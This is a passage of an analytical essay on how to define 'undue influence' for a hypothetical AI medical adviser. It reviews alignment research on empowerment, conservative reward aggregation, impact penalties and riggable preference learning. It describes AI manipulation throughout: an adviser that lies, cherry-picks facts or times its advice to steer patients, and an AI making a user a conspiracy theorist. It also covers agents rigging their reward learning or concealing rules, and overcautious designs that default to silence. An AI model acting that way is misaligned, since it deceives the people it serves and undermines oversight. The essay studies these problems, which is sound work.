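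The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One observer is almost sure that the output copies the input, and another is almost sure that it is unrelated to the input. Each assigns the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. Yet the first observer's natural latent is the whole message, and the second's is empty. The post constructs other latents for which the two observers agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value implies, but its general bound for such cases is weak.

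The adviser predicts patients far better than its developer does. The developer could still use the theorem, because it requires the two to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For these she might choose the conversation in which a patient decides and the patient's account of it a year later. For free choice to be a natural latent here, each record alone would have to reveal whether the patient chose freely. In the Thursday case neither does, since the transcript doesn't show why the adviser spoke that evening, and a year later the patient is still grateful. Both records reveal that the patient was content, so a search for natural latents would more likely find contentment than freedom. And if the two records had nothing in common, a variable that never changes would meet both conditions, and any rule based on it would be vacuous.

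She could replace one of the records with the adviser's own planning, where the evidence of steering would be. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss a case like this. Their examples are a gas, a die and a simple random process. Their theorem also doesn't rule out a good definition of free choice that isn't a natural latent. She could still use that definition, but with no guarantee that the adviser's model contains it.

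### How the parts of a mind treat one another

Wentworth has a separate reason to expect a True Name for non-manipulation. He argues that a capable mind must stop the parts working on small problems from taking over the rest. He admits that this argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it suggests that a principle exists but doesn't show what it is.

He also corrected Byrnes's story of the man with the wet sweater. A planner whose goal is drying would gain nothing by deleting the man's wish to look nice, but it could take over the attention his other goals need. Byrnes replied that a man who loses track of his goal will later notice that he failed and learn from it. The only lesson Byrnes could draw for AI was the obvious one, to have it keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and feel bad when it goes against them.

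A reader defended Wentworth with a different example. Someone who needs to buy food may tie a string round his finger as a reminder, but he never considers making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. Both plans would influence his later self, so something must explain why he considers only one, even if his brain handles a single problem at a time.

Another reader suggested that each part of the mind might be given a deliberately narrow problem to solve. The part that plans a trip to the shop can choose to turn left at the lights, but its list of actions doesn't include brainwashing the person into caring only about the shop. An adviser built this way would plan its explanation without any model of how the patient will react. This rule permits a standard account of the two treatments and rules out waiting for a cheerful evening, so it is neither vacuous nor impossible. But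 it also prevents the adviser from anticipating that the patient will misunderstand. Wentworth's argument alone can't be tested this way because it doesn't yet supply a rule.

### Predictable ends and unpredictable means

Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", which builds on earlier work by Yudkowsky, supplies a definition. Something is an agent, from an observer's point of view, if the observer can predict where it will end up better than how it will get there. For example, a patient's daughter may be sure that her mother will be walking again by spring without knowing whether she will manage it through surgery, tablets or determination.

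This makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance, but Byrnes doesn't dismiss it for that reason. Temperature is still a legitimate concept, even though an observer who knew everything would follow each particle and wouldn't need it.

Whether the definition can guide the adviser depends on the observer. Suppose the rule is that the patient must remain a Vingean agent. If the adviser is the observer, it can predict her steps as easily as her destination, so she isn't an agent whatever it does, and it can't follow the rule. Demski accepts that agents in this sense "vanish in the limit of cognition". If the observer is her daughter, the definition carries across models much better, since any accurate model could calculate what the daughter would find hard to predict. But the rule then permits too much. Byrnes points out that a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips, who then carries out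 a clever plan to make them, is still a Vingean agent. None of the adviser's four options, including the lie about the tablets, would make the patient's next steps easier for her daughter to guess, so the rule excludes none of them.

Demski replied by shifting attention from agency to the way opinions change. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about how people should regard their own later opinions:

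P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

By this principle, a patient who learns that by Friday she will be 80% confident that the operation is right for her should be 80% confident already. The principle has exceptions, such as when people expect to forget what they had for lunch or to judge badly when drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if it fits the principle and illegitimate otherwise. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in what they want as legitimate.

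The principle implies that her confidence today equals the average of the levels she thinks she may reach later. Suppose she is at 55% on Monday, and a nurse tells her that the adviser will bring her to 80% by Friday whatever the facts are. If she trusted the process, she would move to 80% at once. It is more sensible for her to stay at 55%, and doing so shows that she considers the process illegitimate. She can trust a balanced account in advance because it might move her either way.

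Some of the adviser's options are therefore legitimate and others aren't, so a rule based on legitimacy is neither vacuous nor impossible to follow. Which options count as legitimate depends on how much she knows about the adviser's methods when she is asked, and Demski expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complex as human values. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a more useful word than "not manipulating", but he thinks it describes a complicated mix of desires about how to learn from an AI, and so isn't a True Name.

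### Empowerment

Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that AI systems should optimise for people's empowerment, roughly their ability to control their future whatever they turn out to want. Byrnes took him to be hoping that a system would work out what it means for itself not to be manipulated, and then apply that understanding to people. He doubts that the understanding would transfer, because a machine that wants paperclips will resist manipulation only to prevent the loss of paperclips that would follow if it stopped wanting them. Unlike people, it isn't trying to find out what it wants, so it doesn't need a concept of manipulation that covers interference with that process.

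Cannell answered that this wasn't quite his view. He expects a powerful system to have a notion of its own empowerment, since control over its surroundings helps with almost any long-term goal, but he said that this alone would produce a dangerous sociopath. He also said that being empowered is not the same as being free from manipulation, because manipulating people might be the best way for a system that optimised for their empowerment to increase their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment will face this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

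His concession matters a lot in the hospital example. The simplest measure of empowerment counts the outcomes a patient's actions could bring about. She can accept or refuse the operation whatever the adviser says, so a rule against reducing her empowerment on this measure rules out nothing the adviser could say. Telling the adviser to maximize her empowerment does rank its options, but if the operation would let her climb stairs and travel again, it ranks them by how likely she is to have the operation. The false claim about the tablets ranks first, since it gives a 90% chance that she has it.

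### Explaining without steering

The remaining proposal is that the adviser should give the patient relevant information without optimising for what she ends up wanting. Unlike the earlier rule about foresight, this one lets the adviser predict her decision and only forbids using that prediction to decide what to tell her, so even a perfect forecaster could follow it.

Byrnes thinks the proposal has considerable merit and fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it. He wants advanced AI mainly to discover important truths and explain them to people, and he doesn't believe that a brain-like system can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. He thinks it has to notice when the listener is confused and keep looking for a clearer explanation. That is optimisation aimed at the listener's beliefs, and since beliefs shape desires, a strict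 version of the proposal would forbid good teaching along with manipulation.

Some readers tried to narrow the rule. One suggested that the AI should aim for people to fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not to accept its conclusion. If someone understood an argument and still dismissed it because of a prior bias, the AI would not try further to persuade them. Another would let the AI influence people's beliefs on the questions they ask it, mostly regardless of what they do with the answers, and have it say so openly when it goes further. A third noted that believers in a conspiracy theory are just as keen for others to understand it, and can't tell that they aren't the helpful nerd.

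The developer can check whether the adviser follows the first suggestion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adviser can choose between two accurate explanations. After the first, the patient can answer seven out of ten questions about her treatments and has a 50% chance of choosing the operation. After the second, she can answer nine and has an 80% chance. The adviser should use the second explanation, even if it instead gave her an 80% chance of choosing the tablets. The developer can simulate both cases and see whether the adviser switches explanations. The same check would show whether the adviser waits until Thursday to help the patient understand or to get her to choose surgery.

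This version of the rule has content and can be followed, but someone has to write the ten questions. If nine are about how often the operation succeeds and only one is about the two months in bed, an adviser that aims only to improve patients' understanding will still send more of them to surgery.

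## Whether caution among rival meanings leaves anything permitted

A developer who can't decide which questions test understanding, or which account of manipulation is right, could keep several candidate meanings of "undue influence" and let her adviser do only what is acceptable under all of them. Armstrong told AXRP that a system can always be conservative in this way across the different ways of extending a concept. If the correct meaning is among the candidates, any action that is acceptable under all of them is acceptable under the correct one. But there may be no such action, which would leave the adviser with nothing to do.

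This happens with the patient choosing between an operation and tablets. Her chance of picking the operation is 30% if the adviser stays silent, and it would be 60% after long, informed reflection. Suppose the developer's list has three meanings of undue influence. Under A, influence is undue if it includes a false claim. Under B, it is undue if it moves her chance more than 10 percentage points from what it would be if the adviser stayed silent. Under C, it is undue if it leaves her chance more than 10 percentage points from what it would be after long, informed reflection.

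| What the adviser does | Chance she picks the operation | A: no false claim | B: close to silence | C: close to reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Gives a balanced account | 55% | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| States true facts selected to favour the operation | 80% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Makes a false claim about the tablets | 90% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

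No option satisfies all three meanings, and better wording wouldn't help, because B requires the adviser to leave her between 20% and 40%, while C requires between 50% and 70%. Each meaning does permit something when used alone.

Silence and the balanced account each pass two tests, so counting passes produces a tie. The developer could break the tie by adding a fourth meaning, but then the result depends on how she divides her list. If she treats a week's reflection and a month's reflection as separate meanings, and both would bring the patient to about 60%, the balanced account wins by three passes to two, even though nobody has learned anything more about undue influence.

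### Planning for the worst case

Grading the options, instead of passing or failing them, usually identifies a best option. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule of this kind for robots. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works on the terrain she has in mind but forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that follows her function literally may drive straight into the lava.

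Their robot treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants. Her training maps had no lava, so a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote, and the robot considers both likely. It then plans for the worst case:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ).

Here ξ is a possible route, φ(ξ) lists its features, such as the amount of grass it crosses, and each w is a set of weights that might express what Alice really wants. The robot scores each route with the weights that give that route its lowest score, then takes the route whose lowest score is highest.

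In simulated tests on maps with 5% lava, this robot avoided the lava far more reliably than a literal one, even without a lava detector. It did less well when its only information about the terrain came from a classifier trained on the familiar types. In another test, which resembles splintering more closely, two sensors gave matching readings on the training maps, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The map also contained a target that both sensors identified correctly, and the cautious robot went there. The adviser, however, has no option that satisfies both B and C.

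The developer can still apply the worst-case rule to her patient if she turns each meaning into a score. A gives 1 for a truthful option and 0 for a lie. B gives 1 minus the distance from 0.30, and C gives 1 minus the distance from 0.60.

| What the adviser does | A | B | C | Lowest score | Lowest score if B's penalty doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
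| Gives a balanced account | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Selects true facts | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Makes a false claim | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The balanced account wins by 0.75 to 0.70. But if B subtracts twice the distance instead, the balanced account falls to 0.50 and silence wins. Raising B's penalty by a fifth is enough to produce a tie. The developer can't tell from the original cases which version to use, because none of them required weighing ten points of movement away from silence against ten points of distance from reflection. Although she avoided choosing a meaning, what the adviser does now depends on the scale she chooses for each one.

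Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their own rule. Adding a constant to every option's features never changes which option has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst-case score. They conclude that rewards need a reference point. In the patient's case, suppose the developer measures every score relative to silence. The balanced account is then 0.25 better under C and 0.25 worse under B, so its lowest score is −0.25, and silence wins with 0. If she measures relative to the balanced account instead, silence has the lowest score of −0.25 and the balanced account wins. The reference option always scores 0, so it can lose only to an option that scores higher under every meaning.

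They tried several reference points. When the reference point is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is if it is very unsure. Its average behaviour on the training maps worked best, probably because the test maps were similar. They expected the right reference point to vary with the situation. For an adviser, the equivalent would be the conduct of the doctor who explains a treatment, which favours the balanced account. This is an attractive default, but the doctor couldn't predict his patient's reaction as the adviser can.

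The developer must also decide whether to look for the worst case once per conversation or once per sentence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that doing it at every step made their robot more robust, partly because they were working from a limited sample of possible weights. It is also more conservative, since a different candidate can give the lowest score each time. Suppose the adviser mentions a benefit, which raises the patient's chance of choosing the operation to 65%, and then a drawback, which brings it back to 30%. Adding up the scores after each sentence gives the conversation 1.65 under both B and C, while silence gets 2.00 under B and 1.40 under C. The conversation therefore has the better worst case when the developer judges it as a whole. If the developer takes the worst case after each sentence, the conversation gets only 1.35, because B gives the lower score to the first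 sentence and C to the second. That is less than the 1.40 for silence, so the adviser says nothing. The patient ends up with a 30% chance of choosing the operation either way, but only the conversation tells her why she might or might not want it.

A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the likely candidates. This can't be the only requirement, because the candidates may all assign an action the same very low reward.

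### Adding logarithms

Armstrong suggests a gentler way to combine candidates, which is to add the logarithms of their scores. Each meaning then has diminishing returns, so the adviser gains more by raising a low score than by raising a high one by the same amount. He thinks people's own values can be combined because they work roughly like this. Most people have never decided how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, for example, but hardly any plausible answer leads to a world without art or without people.

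With natural logarithms, the balanced account scores −0.34 and silence −0.36, so the balanced account wins narrowly. The lie scores minus infinity, however much B and C approve of it, because A gives it a zero. Unlike the worst-case rule, this method has the advantage that the ranking stays the same if the developer multiplies all of B's scores by the same number, since every option's total changes by the same amount.

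Doubling B's penalty is different because it lowers B's score for the balanced account but leaves its score for silence at 1. The balanced account drops to −0.74 overall, and silence ranks first again. B now gives the lie a negative score, which has no logarithm. With this method, the developer doesn't have to compare the units of her scores, but she still has to decide how bad an action must be to score zero.

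If the adviser can choose its words finely enough to produce any chance it likes, each point between 30% and 60% that improves C's score lowers B's. The worst-case rule and the sum of logarithms then both give 45% the highest score. The adviser might reach 45% by giving a truthful account that omits a few of the operation's benefits. That account is 15 points from each baseline, so it fails the original versions of both B and C, whereas silence and the balanced account each fail only one. The adviser would also be picking facts for their effect on the patient's decision, which is a large part of what people dislike about manipulation.

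Armstrong describes conservative combination as "more a placeholder than a full method" and says it doesn't really work for values that are strictly opposed. A system that values both paperclips and human flourishing can produce more of each, but no such compromise exists between flourishing and extreme suffering. Filan's bank balance example also allows no compromise once one extension has reversed, though Armstrong would want some evidence that the person's wishes do reverse.

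The adviser could face this problem even without such an oddity. One of the learned rules discussed earlier fitted both human cases but treated a hidden aim as a merit. Suppose the developer's list contains that rule and another that treats a hidden aim as a fault, and each scores conduct 1 if it is acceptable under that rule and 0 otherwise. Every option then gets a 0 from one of the rules, so the worst-case scores are all 0 and the sums of logarithms are all minus infinity. This leaves the adviser with no reason to prefer any option to another. To prevent this, the developer has to remove bad rules from the list, which takes some of the judgement she hoped caution would make unnecessary.

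### Adjusting the amount of caution

A system that always plans for the worst would be a nuisance on ordinary questions, where the rival meanings agree. Armstrong therefore proposes that a system should become conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters a lot. He contrasts this with other cautious designs, such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. The quantilizer's designer has to choose the fraction, and Armstrong argues that the method gives no way to determine how cautious the system needs to be in a given situation.

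One way to follow his proposal would be to combine the average of the candidates' scores with the lowest score, giving the lowest more weight as splintering increases. With the original scores, silence and the balanced account both average 0.90, because the balanced account gains as much under C as it loses under B. Since they tie on the average, any weight on the lowest score makes the balanced account the better choice.

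This would let the adviser give directions to the X-ray department, but it helps less with advice about treatment. When a patient has a lot to learn, and so most needs advice, what she would choose if the adviser said nothing is far from what she would choose after reflection. An adviser that can calculate both choices would be near maximum caution most of the time. It could also be least cautious when caution is most needed, because the candidate meanings may all permit a new kind of steering, as they did when the adviser was open about its aim.

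### Comparing every option with doing nothing

The developer could do without scales by asking only whether each meaning prefers an option to silence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a rule of this kind for a neighbouring problem, in which an AI system can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Their candidates are the reward functions that a person might come to have, not meanings of a word. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

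EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ.

Each θ is a state of mind the person could reach, EU_θ(π) is the expected value of the policy as judged from that state, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, their rule is to choose one that can't be improved for some states of mind without becoming worse for others.

The rule doesn't require comparing one θ's units with another's, so doubling a penalty makes no difference. It can always be satisfied, because doing nothing always passes, but doing nothing may be the only option that passes. In one of their examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob now wants the system never to show him any, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to show them. For every policy other than inaction, at least one version of Bob would prefer inaction. The patient's adviser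 does no better under the same test. B prefers silence to anything that moves her, so the adviser may only stay silent.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's possible preferences an AI should serve. They find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. One of the eight requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, which makes inaction the only optimal policy in most of the examples. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory that settles conflicts between possible preferences.

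Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed something similar as a stopgap in 2024. He didn't know how to formally distinguish counsel from manipulation, so he suggested penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, since plain factual information can change what a person wants.

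Harms replied, in the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there. It shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. He pictures a mind as having one part that models the world and another that judges how desirable outcomes are. When he learned on his way home that an accident had closed the road, he took a detour, but he wanted to get home as much as before.

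Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. He had been thinking of only two rules, one against changing what a person is trying to do at the moment and one against changing what she would want after ideal reflection. Harms's rule lies between them, but Byrnes still considers it too abstract to install in the brain-like systems he studies.

The distinction permits much ordinary advice. A patient who wants to keep walking can hear about the two months in bed and change her plan without changing that wish. But the rule also lets the adviser select facts to favour the operation, and even lie about the tablets, because neither changes what she ultimately wants. The developer would need a separate ban on falsehood, and that ban would still allow the adviser to select facts.

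The division between the two parts of the mind is also unclear in the Thursday case. If the patient's dread of being in bed is one of her values, the adviser has bypassed it by waiting. If it is a poor estimate of how those two months would feel, the adviser has only helped her reach a different estimate. Harms adds an exception that makes his rule even more permissive. The AI could tell the story about pigs if the story were needed to offset some other pressure and keep his values closer to what they would have been without the AI. Under this exception, an adviser could deliberately play on a patient's feelings.

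Meaning C measures from ideal reflection, so it would allow advice that changes values for the better. Byrnes thinks this deserves consideration, but he isn't sure that reflection has a definite result. A person with unlimited time to think might go mad, and he asks what fraction of people would arrive at true beliefs. The patient's figure of 60% might then depend on how long she reflects and with whom, and anyone using C would have to decide both.

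### Penalties for having an impact

Some AI safety researchers would use an impact penalty to limit how much a system changes the world, whatever its task. Changing a person's goals tends to have large effects later, so the penalty might discourage manipulation without anyone having to define manipulation. Byrnes objects that good advice also changes people's goals and can have effects just as large.

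This can go very badly for a second patient, who wrongly believes that the tablets would ruin her kidneys and so has an 80% chance of choosing the operation if the adviser says nothing. A balanced account would correct her and lower the chance to 30%. Falsely confirming her belief would leave it at 80%. If the adviser is penalized for changing her decision, measured from silence, the penalty is 50 points for the correction and zero for the lie.

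Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and others, measures impact differently. It penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This is meant to stop the AI from gaining power or causing side effects. Armstrong and Gorman say that it succeeds in typical situations but not in general, because the quantity it measures doesn't always track the power it is meant to limit. The safeguard can therefore splinter in the same way as the concept it was supposed to protect.

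A developer could adapt the method to preserve what the patient is able to attain. But a simple measure of this would penalize none of the adviser's four options, for the same reason that none of them reduced her empowerment. Byrnes objects that the method treats agents as free to choose what they do and ignores what causes their choices. If the developer accounts for those causes by calculating what the patient will attain given her likely choices, the method again penalizes anything that changes her mind, which would discourage the adviser from correcting the second patient about her kidneys.

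### What silence costs

Most of these methods treat doing nothing as the safe choice, but it can be a poor one for the patient. If a hundred people like the first patient go without advice, about 30 choose the operation, whereas about 60 would choose it after informed reflection. So at least 30 or so end up with a treatment they would have rejected if they had thought it through. When people are given a balanced account, the gap between the number who choose the operation and the number who would choose it after informed reflection is only five.

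Byrnes considers a more general version of this danger in a 2025 post, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He imagines an AI that has learned to value something like corrigibility or human flourishing, and then thinks of an action that fits some of the concept's associations very well and others badly. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. A person would keep thinking and consulting her social instincts until she had a view. An AI without those instincts might form a preference more or less at random. It might replace the old concept with new ones that it had no feelings about, and become callous. Or it might dislike every option and do nothing "until it gets outcompeted".

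An adviser that gives no advice whenever its candidate meanings disagree could lose out to commercial competitors. The hospital would replace it with a product that does give advice, and the product that gives it most freely may be the one whose developer worried least about undue influence. The cautious developer would have kept her own system from manipulating anyone, but patients would be getting their advice from the competing product.

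Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot. It avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected that the robot would have to ask its designer what she wanted.

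## Whether people can settle the meaning when their answers can be influenced

When its candidate meanings of "undue influence" conflict, the adviser could also ask the patient or the developer and follow the answer, which seems better than falling silent. Armstrong considers the moment a concept splinters an excellent time to ask, at least for systems that need human feedback but can't ask for it constantly. A commenter on his proposal found this intuitive because people want a human assistant to be careful and ask for help when he is surprised by what he sees and torn about what to do next.

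### Choosing the question

The adviser first has to detect that the features it associates with a concept no longer occur together. Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that a system can use new, unlabelled cases to find out which features have separated. A commenter warned that uncertainty measures prevent many failures but won't detect every bad situation, and Armstrong agreed that detection is a matter of degree.

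The adviser then needs a question whose answer will change what it does. Suppose its candidates are the three meanings from the earlier example, and it considers them equally likely. A forbids false claims, B forbids moving the patient far from what she would choose if the adviser said nothing, and C forbids leaving her far from what she would choose after long reflection. Suppose also that the patient answers according to whichever meaning she has in mind.

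| Question to the patient | Answer if she means A | If B | If C | Information gained | Chance that the adviser then acts acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I make a false claim? | No | No | No | 0 bits | 67% |
| May I select true facts to favour the operation? | Yes | No | No | 0.92 bits | 67% |
| May I give a balanced account? | Yes | No | Yes | 0.92 bits | 100% |

Without asking a question, the adviser has a 67% chance of acting acceptably, because silence and the balanced account are each acceptable under two of the three meanings. The first question is useless because its answer is the same under all three. The second and third are equally informative, but only the third helps. If she says no to selected facts, the adviser still can't tell B from C, which differ on whether silence and the balanced account are acceptable. If she says yes to a balanced account, the adviser can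 give one without finding out whether she means A or C.

Real answers are less reliable, so the adviser would adjust its probabilities instead of crossing meanings off:

P(meaning | answer) ∝ P(answer | meaning) · P(meaning).

This still assumes that she means one of the three. On Armstrong's view, more questions help only if she has a preference that she hasn't described in enough detail. For example, a robot told to put one Lego block on top of another might flip the block over instead. People can see at once that this doesn't count, and one more instruction will fix it. If the preference itself is underdetermined, the system has to resolve the ambiguity some other way.

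The adviser can't directly see which kind of preference a person has. It could ask the same question in several ways, on the theory that someone with a settled preference should give much the same answer each time.

### When the wording changes the answer

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a ban on false claims is enough. She could ask the patient, "May the adviser influence your decision as long as everything it says is true?" or "May the adviser choose which truths you hear, as long as it never lies?" Both questions describe the same rule. Suppose the patient has a 70% chance of saying yes to the first and a 40% chance of saying yes to the second. Among a hundred patients like her, at least about 30 would answer differently depending on which question they got.

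Those patients may have a settled view that one of the questions obscures, in which case a better question might reveal it. But if they have no settled view, rewording the question can't reveal one, and whoever chooses the wording helps to decide the rule.

The problem is worse because the question is about influence. The second wording may make the patient realize for the first time that an adviser can steer her without lying. She may then start to distrust what it has told her about the operation and lean towards the tablets. The adviser can predict this effect, so before it asks her what counts as undue influence, it should check whether asking would unduly influence her. But it can't check that without already knowing what counts as undue influence.

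Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that this is a general feature of asking people what they want. They cite the finding that people think better of a medical treatment when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. People's stated preferences also vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

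*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how the wording of a question affects the answers people give when training AI systems. The researchers taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, then showed them pairs of routes. One group of nine people had to say which route they preferred, another nine which had "better immediate outcomes", and a third nine which reflected "better decision-making". The question about outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift towards the route that scored more points along the way. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a new wording designed to push answers towards one standard significantly pushed them towards a different one.

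Other interventions had clearer effects. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the researchers displayed a number beside each route, either the points it collected or how far it fell short of the best play. They didn't tell anyone to use the number, but both displays significantly shifted people's choices towards the measure shown.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this as good news for developers, because better questions can help people express what they value in a form that a learning algorithm can use. That conclusion is fair for the game, where everyone had learned the correct scores beforehand. Nobody can give the patient the correct score for undue influence, so a developer who got more consistent answers from her wouldn't know whether the questions had helped her express a view she already held or had given her that view.

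### Learning processes that the learner can steer

So far the developer has chosen the wording. An adviser that chose the wording itself could pick the question most likely to give it an easy rule. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this danger in systems that pursue a goal while still learning what it is.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts whatever the parent says. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a score of 10 if that is the goal, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1 if that is the goal. Whether the child can misuse the process depends on what the parents would say.

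Suppose first that the parents agree, though the child doesn't know on what. By asking either one, the child finds out a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable when the learned goal depends only on such facts about the environment. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where R is a goal, h is everything that the agent has done and observed, and μ is a possible environment. What the agent does can improve its knowledge of μ, but can't change which goal goes with μ.

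Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable. An unriggable process is one in which the average

Σₕ P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, where e(h) is the average of the goals that the agent might hold after history h. The patient's questionnaire fails this test. Under the first wording the adviser learns the lenient rule with probability 0.7, and under the second with probability 0.4. If it could score 10 under the lenient rule and 1 under a stricter one, the first wording would be worth 7.3 to it and the second 4.6.

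In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, and their answers are independent. The child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents happen to disagree, that choice still determines the child's career.

Better forecasting therefore makes asking less safe. The child asks the same question in the last two cases, but it knows the answers in advance in only one of them. An adviser with only a rough idea of its patients can't influence the answers much by choosing between wordings, because it doesn't know what each one will produce. As its model of them improves, it becomes able to shift the average.

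An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which colour it plays, and its goal will be for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can change the goal to a win for its opponent's colour. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the goal will be for white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. An adviser could do something similar with a questionnaire if half of its patients would endorse the lenient rule. Recording every yes as a no and every no as a yes would leave the overall proportion unchanged but give each patient the rule she had rejected.

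A riggable process can also make an agent act against every goal it might have. If asking the mother loses the child one extra point under either goal, the child will still ask her, because it would score 9 rather than 1. In a small simulated world where the mother's answer counted as correct, an agent that already knew she would say "banker" still went to ask her, and scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it could have had by going straight to the money. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Until it heard an answer, it could give the banker goal half the weight, so it took the money and counted this as 4.9 points. By the correct goal, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9.

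The second failure is more worrying for a hospital. If an adviser expects patients to forbid the selection of facts, it does better by leaving the matter unclear. It might do this without ever telling a patient anything false about the rule, by judging some other question more urgent.

### Asking before, during or after

The adviser can also affect the answer by choosing when to ask. On Monday, the patient might say that the adviser mustn't wait for a cheerful evening to give her the facts. A month later, grateful and recovered from the operation, she might say she doesn't mind. The eight methods Carroll and colleagues compare differ in whose judgement counts. They apply to preferences in general, but views about undue influence can change in the same way.

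| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| At each moment, the person as she then is | Changing her into someone easier to satisfy pays off |
| The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections don't count, so any influence that wins her over is fine |
| The person as she was at the start | It can lock her in, and can still give the AI a reason to change her |
| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that, and may still change her |
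| At each moment, the person as she then is, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Inaction is often the only option left |
| The person as she is now, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| One version of her that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
| Every version she could become, each of whom must prefer the result to inaction | Inaction may again be the only option left |

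The first row shows why an AI would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His original self scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but his changed self scores each later one at 100, so the gains outweigh the initial loss by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always choose to change a person if her changed self is on average easier to satisfy. Shorter planning doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait scores well immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it.

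Serving someone's original wishes can give an AI a reason to change him, though the reason is less obvious. The example given is Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. He would hate being one. An AI that serves Derek's original wishes will push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

The second row is close to how developers train many current language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers after reading them, and training makes the system more likely to give the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions if these win people over. Asking the patient after her operation has the same weakness.

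They also show that the mathematics can't identify the right row. If Bob's numbers stay the same but the story changes so that the AI is drawing him into something worthwhile, the influence can seem desirable. They assume throughout that the AI knows exactly what each version of a person would say. Asking more questions would only bring a real adviser closer to that knowledge, and it would still have to decide which answer counts.

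Kanwal and Tran reply that an AI can't avoid influencing people's preferences and that such influence isn't bad in itself, so developers should govern how preferences change. They would let an AI pursue a person's well-being only within limits. One limit is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε.

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D measures how much she would then prefer some readily available alternative, and ε is how much regret the designer will tolerate. Another limit applies to conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as immediate wants and lasting values.

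The adviser that waits until Thursday stays within both limits. The patient ends up grateful, so D is close to zero. Waiting also reduces the conflict between her dread of lying in bed and her wish to walk again, because her friend's phone call has eased the dread. Kanwal and Tran also want changes in preference to rest on good evidence and to stay bounded against manipulation. These further limits would have to exclude the Thursday adviser, but a developer who could already measure manipulation wouldn't need to ask the patient what it is.

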